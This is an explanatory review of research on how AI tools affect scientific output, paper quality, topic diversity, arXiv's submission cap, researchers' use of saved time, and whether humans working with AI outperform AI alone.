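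Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The rise was greatest among people who probably write English as a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed language background from names and institutions, a crude method but workable for a sample this size. Output rose by between 43.0% (arXiv) and 89.3% (bioRxiv) for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by between 23.7% (arXiv) and 46.2% (SSRN) for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is roughly what one would expect if the models of 2023 and 2024 mostly helped with writing, since writing takes longer in a second language.

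Five months later, *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) pointed out a serious flaw. Kusumegi and colleagues counted researchers as using AI from the month the detector first flagged one of their papers, and this alone will produce an apparent gain in output. If each paper has probability *p* of being flagged, a month with *n* papers has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of containing at least one flagged paper, so the starting month is more likely to be a busy one. The month just before it contains no flagged paper by definition, so it is more likely to be a slow one. Kusumegi and colleagues compared later output with that slow month, so a return to normal looks like an increase.

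In the simplest case, an author's papers arrive independently at an average rate of *μ* a month, and the expected output in the month before the first flag is *μ*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.2, this baseline is a fifth too low, so output in every later month appears 25% higher although nothing has changed.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output AI did not affect. Over 1,000 runs, the original method found a significant gain 99.8% of the time. When they assigned adoption dates at random instead, it found one 4.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They also replicated the original study on real arXiv data and found an average gain of 0.36 log points, or about 43%. They then replaced the AI detector with meaningless ones. Flagging abstracts that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave an average gain of 0.37, and flagging abstracts at random gave 0.30.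 The proper detector gave 0.11 when they applied it to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Renault and colleagues leave open whether language models raise output and argue only that this design can't show it. The original team replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that the artifact is real but argued that it is too small to explain the whole association. They also objected to the random flags as a test, because real adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times over-represented among the authors flagged. Some of any real gain would therefore appear in a comparison that was meant to show none.

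Their new estimates avoid dating adoption in the way that caused the trouble, or else build the same distortion into the comparison group.

| How the gain was measured | Estimated rise in output |
|---|---|
| Original study, arXiv | 36.2% |
| Gain beyond that of a random flag that fires equally often | about 13% to 20% |
| People flagged in 2023: first half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17.3% to 25.1% |
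| Against a control group that includes future adopters | about 7% |

The last estimate is deliberately low, because some of the control group later took up language models and presumably gained from them. The before-and-after figure is probably too high, because it has no control group and so counts anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024 as an effect of AI. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise, though, which is reassuring. Kusumegi and colleagues say that none of this is causal, since people choose whether and when to adopt. For example, researchers may turn to a language model because they have three papers to finish.

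This exchange seems to best support a gain of 7% to 25% for arXiv authors who used the models of 2023 and early 2024. The gaps between language groups are also less certain now. The artifact grows with the share of papers that the detector flags, so if the detector flags a larger share of abstracts by authors in Asia, the artifact inflates their gains more. The new estimates don't settle this because they pool all authors.

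*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that another group that inferred AI use from text found 15% higher productivity among users in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Better models or more skilled users could explain the increase, but the same doubts about selection apply. Newer data will not make AI's effect on productivity easier to estimate, because the models have changed greatly since mid-2024 and most researchers now use AI, leaving few non-users for comparison.

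### What polished writing used to tell a reviewer

The number of papers researchers produce is weak evidence of the papers' quality. As a rough test of quality, Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They also used the Flesch score, a standard formula based on sentence and word length, to measure how complex the writing was.

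Among papers with no sign of AI, more complex writing went with a better chance of publication. This is an old pattern, since someone who can write a long, precise sentence about an experiment has usually thought hard about it. Among papers that the detector flagged, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. This reversal appeared on all three servers and in the reviews of 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its referees' scores even for papers it rejects.

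This doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, but it does mean that readers can no longer treat fluent, elaborate prose as a sign of careful work, and for AI-assisted papers should perhaps treat it as a warning. Elaborate prose may be a warning because abstracts tend to be more complex when the model wrote more of them, so the most complex ones come from authors who relied on it most. The outcome measure is also imperfect. Preprints from 2023 onward had at most eighteen months to be published in a journal, so papers from slow fields or slow authors would look weak. The conference reviews don't have that problem, so they strengthen the case.

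Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors may judge papers by the author's reputation and university instead of the prose. The researchers who gained most from AI help with their English could then lose that advantage.

Research that used the older and broader kind of AI studied by Hao and colleagues looks better on the usual measures of quality. Papers that used it received 98.7% more citations a year than other papers, and a larger share of them appeared in the most influential journals. Citations measure attention, though, and these papers may have drawn more of it because AI has been fashionable. The citations were also concentrated, with about 22% of the AI papers receiving 80% of them.

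*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) measures novelty as well as citations, looking at both how a paper combines earlier ideas and what it studies. Papers that used AI scored higher on both kinds of novelty and on short-term and long-term citations. Work that adapted AI to the problems of a field did especially well on new objects of study and on citations. Here too, the researchers who adapt AI to their field may have been more creative to begin with.

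### Is research getting narrower?

Hao and colleagues' results also suggest that AI could benefit individual scientists while harming science as a whole. They represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, then measured the diameter of the clouds formed by random batches of AI papers and of other papers. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

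Hao and colleagues also looked at how scientists respond to one another, by checking how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. In a lively field many do, because researchers argue with, correct and borrow from one another. This happened 22% less often when the shared source was an AI paper. They call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work around one popular result without noticing their neighbours. Some of those neighbours do nearly the same work. Among papers that cited the same source, the closest pairs that did not cite each other were much closer in subject than the closest pairs that did.

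The availability of data best explained the clustering. Topics with plenty of data attracted AI, while a topic's original impact and its priority for funders made almost no difference. Researchers who use machine learning choose topics with data to train on, so questions about the origins of things, where evidence is naturally scarce, get less attention. The clustering doesn't seem to result from AI papers leading to a narrower range of later work, since the papers that cited a given AI paper ranged 3.46% more widely than those that cited a non-AI paper.

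*When AI Meets Science* (2026) supports the idea that AI papers cluster around a few topics. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of AI papers was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Papers that used other formal methods didn't cluster this way, so the clustering is specific to AI rather than common to quantitative work. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had five agent systems and five language models produce 219,655 research ideas without human involvement. The ideas were more alike than papers by humans in the same area, and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. This is a reason for concern about letting agents choose their own questions, but it doesn't show what happens when a scientist chooses among the ideas they produce.

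Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence that AI may instead widen what researchers read. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, before Google had anything comparable. They used records of 246 million arXiv views and downloads to compare readers who arrived from Bing with those who arrived from Google. After the change, the Bing readers opened books at a 26.3% higher rate and went to slightly newer documents with fewer citations. Authors who adopted language models also cited more books, younger papers and slightly less famous ones, but these figures date adoption by the first flagged paper, so the doubts about that method apply here too. Wider reading doesn't rule out crowding, though, since a researcher can find an obscure reference for a very popular question.

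### A study that found almost nothing

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whole fields year by year instead of trying to identify AI users. They used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences, and tested whether the trend in each measure changed after 2022. This avoids both faulty AI detectors and the question of who adopts AI first. But a change confined to AI users can fail to show up in a field's average, and anything else that happened around 2022, including the recovery from COVID, can look like an effect of AI.

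After 2022, 796 of 14,484 English words became significantly more common, including "underscore" and "establish", and 199 became less common, including "good" and "happen". "Delve" was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, after it became well known as a sign of AI writing. Vocabulary is therefore a risky basis for detecting AI text, because the word choices of both authors and models change.

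Most other measures followed their earlier trends. The variety of vocabulary showed no significant change in trend in any field. The use of technical terms kept rising, as it had since 2015, and computer science papers continued to settle into the same standard sections, as they had for years. The exceptions were mostly in quantity. The yearly number of computer science papers from Asia grew by about 1,000 a year before 2023 and by about 4,500 a year afterwards. In North America, the growth increased from about 1,200 to 3,500 a year.

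Bekkerman and colleagues' finding about topics is the most relevant to Hao and colleagues' work. They measured how different two papers are by comparing how often each uses every technical term, with scores from 0 (identical use) to 1 (no terms in common). They averaged the scores over 100,000 random pairs a year. The average hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In health and life sciences it fell faster after 2022, as we would expect if language models were pushing researchers in those fields toward the same subjects.

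The terms responsible included many phrases such as "creative commons", "conflict of interest", "informed consent" and "data availability". Biomedical journals have been standardizing the notices that accompany each article on licences, ethics approval, author contributions and data availability. Two papers on unrelated diseases look more alike if both include the same notices. Once the team removed 105 such phrases, most of the fall disappeared, and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

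The correction is broadly convincing but leaves some doubt. The 105 filtered phrases include "datasets", "statistical analysis" and "study design", which describe research as well as formatting, so the filter may have removed some real convergence in methods. A more cautious test in the supplement still favoured an accelerating loss of diversity in health sciences by about seven to one, but that result disappeared without the 2025 data. Three years of data after 2022 are too few to show whether 2025 was an exception or the start of a trend.

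Hao and colleagues and Bekkerman and colleagues can both be right about most of what they found on whether AI is narrowing science. Hao and colleagues compared papers that use AI methods with papers that don't, while Bekkerman and colleagues compared all papers after 2022 with all papers before it. A small group of papers can be similar to one another without making the whole field more alike. AI papers were 0.75% of Hao and colleagues' sample, and at that share two papers drawn at random would both be AI papers about once in 18,000 draws. The share is higher in recent years, but in most natural sciences it would have to rise a great deal before similarity among AI papers showed up in an average over random pairs.

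The two teams also mean different things by AI. A biologist who asks a chatbot to tidy the discussion section has no particular reason to change topic, but training a neural network requires a large dataset, which affects the choice of topic. Bekkerman and colleagues describe the paradox they are testing as a gain in productivity at the expense of quality, whereas Hao and colleagues' paradox is about breadth. Bekkerman and colleagues' evidence on topics addresses that second paradox, but their finding that vocabulary and technical terminology held steady does not.

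They would really disagree if AI methods took over a field and its topics stayed as varied as ever. Computer science comes closest to such a takeover, and its topics have converged almost linearly since 2015. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to the field gathering around deep learning and later generative AI. Topic diversity began falling long before ChatGPT, and the decline slowed slightly after 2022, so it isn't evidence against language models as writing tools. But it fits Hao and colleagues' account of researchers crowding into areas where AI works.

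### Papers and discoveries

None of these studies measured discoveries. A laboratory that splits one result into three papers triples its output on every count above. The counts can also miss improvements, since researchers who use the time AI saves them to run a better experiment might publish no more than before.

For several months, one study seemed to solve both this problem and the problem of selection. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had given an AI tool for discovering materials to its 1,018 research scientists in random order, so the keenest scientists could not choose to adopt it first. The study's outcomes were also closer to discovery than a count of papers. The paper reported that scientists with the tool found 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the company's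 product innovation rose by 17%.

The author was a doctoral student at MIT. *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper, and the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, praised the paper but later came to doubt its data. They took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in February 2025.

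In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. The author had not requested a withdrawal and was no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. arXiv then removed the paper because of doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-review requirements, according to a note The Atlantic published with a podcast episode in which the author had described the results.

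MIT kept the details confidential, citing student privacy, so the public doesn't know exactly what was wrong. Still, the 44% figure can't be used as evidence, and neither can any forecast that depends on it. People badly wanted such a number. Central bankers and newspapers took up the paper even though it had not passed peer review, and the economists who eventually raised concerns had first praised it.

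### The cap at arXiv

The rising volume of papers is evident at arXiv, which relies on volunteer moderators. They check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards but don't referee them. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the rule a stopgap and gives the numbers behind it.

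| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two, as annual growth rose from about 10% to about 40%. Had the earlier pace continued, arXiv would have received about 25,000 papers in September 2026 instead of about 40,000. The September papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

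Boboris explains that people used to be limited by how fast they could write separate papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond that limit. AI removed the limit. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the work meets its standards, but Gault (2026), writing in 404 Media, quotes arXiv as finding that many submissions now fall short. arXiv describes more thin, narrow papers, more "salami" papers that slice one study into several, and more dense text written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

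This is strong evidence that submissions have increased, but weaker evidence that AI use is the cause. More people may be submitting papers, and research about AI is booming, which would increase submissions even if nobody used AI to write them. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. But Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author at repositories of this kind, which more authors alone would not produce. The arXiv figures also can't be used to judge the average quality of the extra papers, since moderators naturally notice the bad ones.

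The cap has not reduced the total so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That isn't very surprising if only a few authors were submitting very large numbers of papers, because a limit of two a month doesn't affect people who write three a year. The cap was meant to share moderators' time more fairly, which the number of submissions doesn't measure. ICLR has adopted a similar policy for its 2027 conference, limiting authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field.

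Avasthi objects that such caps tie the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare. A scientist whose agents run analyses overnight may legitimately have more than two results a month, and under arXiv's rule even a rejected submission counts toward the limit. The objection is fair in that case, but a moderator with a queue of 40,000 papers can't easily tell that scientist from someone who asked a model for five papers over a weekend, least of all by how well the papers are written.

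## What do researchers do with the time AI saves?

The growth in papers suggests that researchers spend some of the time AI saves on writing more of them. The professors interviewed in *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) wanted instead to hand the boring tasks to AI and give the time to research, students and course design. One of them, Amanda, hoped to spend it "in more sensible ways than writing boring things". Evans (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming researchers’ daily work* that 58% of researchers surveyed by the publisher Elsevier said AI already saved them time, but only 45% felt they had enough time for research.

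*O-Ring Automation*, by the economists Gans and Goldfarb, models this hope mathematically. A product's quality is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining tasks and can do them better. But the worker in this model has nothing else to do with the freed hours, whereas a researcher can start another paper.

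### The price of an hour

Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models*, adapt an ecological model of foraging to research, treating projects as the bushes where a bird looks for berries. The bird picks the easy berries first and should leave once it could do better at another bush. If the bushes are closer together, it should leave each one sooner, with more berries still on it.

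A project begins with a discovery phase of length *s*, in which the researcher forms a hypothesis, runs experiments and looks at the early data. The researcher learns the project's value, *v*, only after this phase, and can then develop the project or drop it and start another. Development includes the work required to publish any paper, *a*, such as making figures, typesetting and submitting, and discretionary work, *b*, such as follow-up experiments, deeper statistics and better prose. The researcher collects a share of *v* that measures how thorough the paper is. This share rises quickly with the first months of discretionary work and then more slowly.

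Researchers in the model want the highest long-run rate of return, *λ*, which is the average value they collect per project divided by the average time they spend per project, including the projects they drop. Each hour spent polishing one paper delays the next and so gives up *λ* in value. Researchers should therefore keep improving a paper until another hour would add less than *λ*, and drop a project if even its best version would earn less than *λ* per hour of development.

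Anything that speeds up research raises *λ*. What happens next depends on which part AI speeds up:

- *Faster discovery* makes researchers choosier, because a replacement for a mediocre project costs less to find. They also develop the projects they keep less thoroughly, because their time has become more valuable and polishing is no quicker than before.
- *Faster required work* makes researchers less thorough for the same reason, but it also makes them less choosy. If AI cuts a day from *a*, a borderline project costs a day less. The price of an hour rises too, but only slightly, because the researcher gains just one day out of all the months between one finished paper and the next.
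- *Faster discretionary work* makes researchers more thorough. If AI doubles the speed of this work, each hour of it achieves twice as much, while *λ* less than doubles because researchers also spend time on other things. The effect on choosiness can go either way.

Duede and colleagues expect researchers in some technical fields, where AI mainly helps to find the best projects, to become more selective. They also think a larger share of investigations may reach publication in fieldwork-based disciplines, where AI mostly speeds up analysis and writing.

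### A worked example

Suppose every project is worth 100 points and the thoroughness of a paper is *b*/(*k* + *b*), where *k* is the months of discretionary work needed to collect half the points. At the best stopping point, the gain from one more month, *k*/(*k* + *b*)², equals the average return per month over the whole project, *b*/((*k* + *b*)(*s* + *a* + *b*)). Rearranging gives *b*² = *k*(*s* + *a*), so the best *b* is the square root of *k*(*s* + *a*).

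| | *s* + *a* (months) | *k* (months) | Best *b* (months) | Thoroughness | Whole project (months) | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 9 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 12 | 6.3 |
| Faster discovery or required work | 4 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 6 | 11.1 |
| Faster discretionary work | 9 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 81% | 11.1 | 7.3 |

Whether AI speeds up discovery or required work, the researcher publishes two papers a year instead of one. Each is less thorough, but together they are worth 78% more points than the single paper. Less thorough papers are not necessarily a loss to science, provided the points measure what science needs.

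The researcher could instead do what the physics professors hoped for, publishing one paper a year and spending all five saved months improving it. Thoroughness would rise to 89%, and the return would be 7.4 points a month. That is better than before AI, but a third less than a colleague gets by moving on after two months. A researcher who kept the old habit of three months' discretionary work would get 10.7 points, about 4% below the maximum. The pressure to skimp is therefore rather weak in this example, and a modest pride in good work could outweigh it.

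In this formula, thoroughness also depends only on the ratio of *s* + *a* to *k*. If AI made everything twice as fast, *s* + *a* would fall to 4.5 months and *k* to half a month. The best *b* would be 1.5 months and thoroughness would stay at 75%, with a paper every six months. The same is true of the full model, since speeding everything up equally only changes the units of time. Duede and colleagues' conclusion that AI impels researchers "to do more, less well" therefore follows only if AI speeds up discovery and required work more than it speeds up discretionary work.

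It isn't obvious that saving time with AI makes researchers less thorough. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports a June 2024 survey in which researchers at two large German organizations most often used AI to test ideas, write code and draft papers, uses that span every phase of a project. Sensitivity analyses, which check whether a result holds under different assumptions, are optional and consist largely of code, which AI agents now write well. Tao's remark that his papers have become richer is also consistent with AI speeding up optional work. AI helps much less when a biologist's follow-up takes another three months at the bench, so thoroughness seems more likely to fall in that kind of research.

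Researchers have no reason to be choosy in this example, because they gain nothing by dropping a project for another of the same value. Suppose instead that half of all projects are worth 100 points and half are worth 50, with five months of discovery, four months of required work and *k* = 1.

| | Lowest value worth developing | Thoroughness of the 100-point projects |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 43 points | 78% |
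| Discovery cut from 5 months to 1 | 76 points | 71% |
| Required work cut from 4 months to 1 | 26 points | 75% |
| Discretionary work twice as fast | 40 points | 83% |

Before AI, the researcher develops both kinds of project. If AI speeds up discovery, they drop every 50-point project and look for a better one. If it speeds up the required work instead, they also publish an occasional 30-point result that they would once have set aside.

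### If rewards change

Duede and colleagues hold the rewards for papers fixed, which is reasonable because researchers change their habits faster than institutions change their rules. But if everyone publishes more, each paper may count for less in a job application. That alone would not make papers more thorough. If every paper counted half as much, another month of polishing and a new project would both lose half their value, so the best *b* would not change. Researchers would only have to publish more to earn the same reward. Grafström (2025) likewise argues in *The workload paradox* that rising expectations quickly absorb the time AI saves academics.

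Researchers would do more discretionary work if thoroughness were rewarded more steeply. In the example with equal projects, a paper that is 67% thorough earns 67% of the points. If hiring committees instead squared the thoroughness, a paper that is 50% thorough would earn 25% of the points. A researcher whose discovery or required work AI had sped up would then spend 3.4 months on discretionary work and reach 77% thoroughness, slightly above the 75% from before AI. Journals could get a similar result by refusing papers below 80%. Researchers would then spend four months on discretionary work and finish a project in eight months, earning only a tenth fewer points per month.

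Incentives probably push researchers to spend the time AI saves on producing more papers rather than on more thorough work. A committee that only counted papers would give a researcher no reason to do more than journals require. In Elsevier's survey, 68% of researchers said the pressure to publish had increased over the past two to three years. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* argues that tenure reviews push scientists toward safe projects that reliably yield papers. To reward thoroughness, committees and journals would also have to recognize it, which is harder now that polished prose is no longer a sign of careful work.

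### If AI makes mistakes

The model assumes that AI adds no errors and costs almost nothing. Duede and colleagues chose these assumptions to show that even the AI its enthusiasts imagine would have side effects. Real AI output needs checking, and any checking a researcher must do before publication adds to *a*. If checking adds more time than AI saves on the rest of the required work, the effects of faster required work reverse, so researchers become choosier and more thorough but produce less value per month.

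Only three of the physics professors interviewed had tried AI for literature reviews, and they reported that checking the results took longer than doing the review from scratch. Half of the professors had used AI for figures, mostly by having it write the plotting code, and they found it very useful. A wrong plot is usually easier to spot than a missing reference. Models have improved a lot since those interviews, so AI might do better at literature reviews today.

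Running the AI also takes time. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) includes the time sheet of a researcher who delegated all the content creation in a ten-day project to AI agents. The researcher worked about 80 hours, spending 42 on building and operating the scripts that ran the agents and eight on framing the question. This was a single project, and the scripts would presumably take less time in a second one. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) draw on Grafström's model to argue that AI probably increases researchers' total work, because it leaves them more tasks that need judgement and creates new tasks, such as verifying output and complying with rules about AI.

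The model also leaves out a link between errors and thoroughness. In discretionary work, researchers rerun an analysis under different assumptions and rule out other explanations. If AI leads them to cut this work short, they lose some of their best chances to catch mistakes AI made earlier in the project.

### If time is not the only limit

In the model, researchers can always start another project, but in practice they also have to wait for other people. A respondent quoted in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) pointed out that AI can't speed up peer review or co-authors' replies. Waiting alone doesn't invalidate the model, because the mathematics allows for several projects at once and the researcher can work on another in the meantime.

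But if a laboratory has enough money, samples or equipment for only one project a year, the five saved months can go only into improving that project, which is the 89% case, or into shorter hours. So the common hope is most realistic where something other than researchers' time limits the number of projects. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that many of them lack the means to test their ideas. If they lack people to run experiments, though, time is still the limit, and they will probably spend the hours AI saves on more experiments.

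### What researchers say they do

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, the most direct evidence on this question, scientists said they put most of the time AI saved them into more research. That could mean writing more papers or improving the ones they had, so we can't tell from the survey whether Duede and colleagues are right.

Surveys of technical workers point more clearly toward doing more things. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's own engineers and researchers. For most kinds of task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, including useful but tedious documentation and nice-to-have dashboards. This extra work resembles the lower bar for projects in the model. However, some people spent much more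 time on tasks with Claude, often to clean up its code. Anthropic also could not tell where the saved time went.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, surveyed 349 technical workers, of whom 129 were academics and doctoral students. It asked separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected such a gap, because people take on low-value tasks once AI makes them quick to do. The worked example has a similar gap, with twice as many papers but only 78% more value. The survey's figures are uncertain because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and in an earlier METR study people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

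In an older survey that asked about this hope more directly, *If generative AI is saving academics time*, Watermeyer, Lanclos and Phipps (2024) found "scant evidence" among 284 British academics that anyone was using AI to slow down and think. Respondents talked almost entirely about productivity and meeting performance demands, and one had more than tripled their grant applications within a year. Watermeyer explained in Times Higher Education's *AI will add to 'academic drudgery' without 'violent awakening'* that some feared managers would notice the saved time and fill it with other tasks. The tools of 2023 saved much less time than today's, but academics still face the pressures the respondents described.

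Outside universities, the evidence is mixed. ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* describes an eight-month study of 200 workers at an American technology company, who worked longer hours, at a faster pace and on a wider range of tasks once they had AI, though nobody required them to use it. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) reports a randomized experiment with 6,000 office workers. Those who used the AI tool spent three fewer hours a week on email, which they could cut on their own, but no less time in meetings, which they could shorten only if everyone agreed.

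In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), however, workers who used AI spent some of the time they saved on leisure, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time at work. Duede and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because the researchers in it never stop working. Academics who feel less pressure to publish might also take some of the time off, and Castellacci and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reduce academics' workload.

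## When does a researcher with AI do better than AI alone?

Scientists who say that AI saves them time are comparing themselves with AI to themselves without it. Now that models can run whole projects, a laboratory can also leave the researcher out, so a partnership has to do better than the AI alone as well as the person alone. This is called *complementarity*, and it is a stricter test than augmentation, which only requires doing better than the person alone. A beginner at chess plays far better with a strong engine's advice, but the two of them can't play better than the engine alone unless the beginner is sometimes right when the engine is wrong.

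### Knowing when to overrule

Suppose a researcher and a model read the same 100 published analyses and decide which contain a serious error. The researcher gets 70 right. The first column of the table shows a model that gets 80 right, and the second shows a later model that gets 95 right. All the numbers are invented.

| | First model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 67 |
| Only the model right | 25 | 28 |
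| Only the researcher right | 15 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Model alone | 80 | 95 |
| Researcher alone | 70 | 70 |

The researcher and the first model disagree on 40 analyses. The researcher is right in 15 of them and the model in 25. If the researcher always knew who was right, the pair would score 95. If the researcher tossed a coin each time, the pair would score 75, halfway between the researcher's 70 and the model's 80. Let *h* be the share of the 15 cases in which the researcher overrules the model, and *f* the share of the 25 cases in which they do. The pair then scores 80 + 15*h* − 25*f*, which is higher than the model's score alone only if *h* is more than 1.67 times *f*. For example, a researcher who overrules the model in two thirds of the 15 cases and one fifth of the 25 brings the pair's score to 85.

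With the later model, the score is 95 + 3*h* − 28*f*, so the pair beats the model alone only if *h* is more than nine times *f*. The same researcher, with the same *h* and *f*, now lowers the score to about 91. They know as much as before and are just as good at spotting the model's mistakes, but the model makes so few that their own errors outweigh their corrections, and they would do better to accept every answer.

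The example leaves out two ways a researcher can help. The researcher may know something the model doesn't, such as that the incubator failed on Tuesday, which makes it much easier to tell when to overrule the model. The researcher and the model can also divide the work, so that nobody has to choose between two complete answers.

### The experiments before 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI they tested is now out of date, but they remain the broadest evidence on how people use AI advice.

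The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average gap (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

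On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two working alone did better still. The last two rows match the invented example. Working together beat the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, but did worse when it was the AI.

One experiment in the collection shows the contrast especially well because it used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and the pair got 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI got 73%, and the pair got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The arithmetic above gives another possible explanation: when the AI is stronger relative to the person, there are fewer mistakes the person can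 correct, even if they are equally good at judging when to trust it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The kind of task made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together, but showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did slightly better (+0.19), although with only 34 results this could be chance. Research involves a good deal of creation, so it may suit working with AI better than the average suggests.

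There are two further reasons to be cautious about applying these results to science. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. The analysis also left out any task that a person or an AI could not do alone, which rules out many of the projects researchers most want help with.

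### Trials on research and software

Brodeur and colleagues' *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (2025) came closer than any other trial of research work to testing all three arrangements. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published papers and looked for errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead with as little human guidance as possible.

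Teams without AI reproduced the results about as often as AI-assisted teams and 57 percentage points more often than AI-led teams. They also found 0.7 more major errors per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams. Under Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern, the assisted teams should have benefited from AI, because the people were much better than the AI. Perhaps they spent time prompting ChatGPT that they would otherwise have spent reading the code. The trial used 2024 chatbots, which could do far less on their own than current agents, so the large gap it found between people and AI is out of date. Its finding that assistance can make people worse at noticing errors is more likely to still hold, because it concerns the people.

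METR, whose 2026 survey found a gap between speed and value, ran a stricter trial with software developers in 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%).

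METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Neither result is statistically significant, and both probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others declined to take part for the same reason, and perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

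Time per task had also become harder to define because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long either task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. Neither trial included a group in which AI did the tasks alone, so the trials can measure augmentation but not complementarity.

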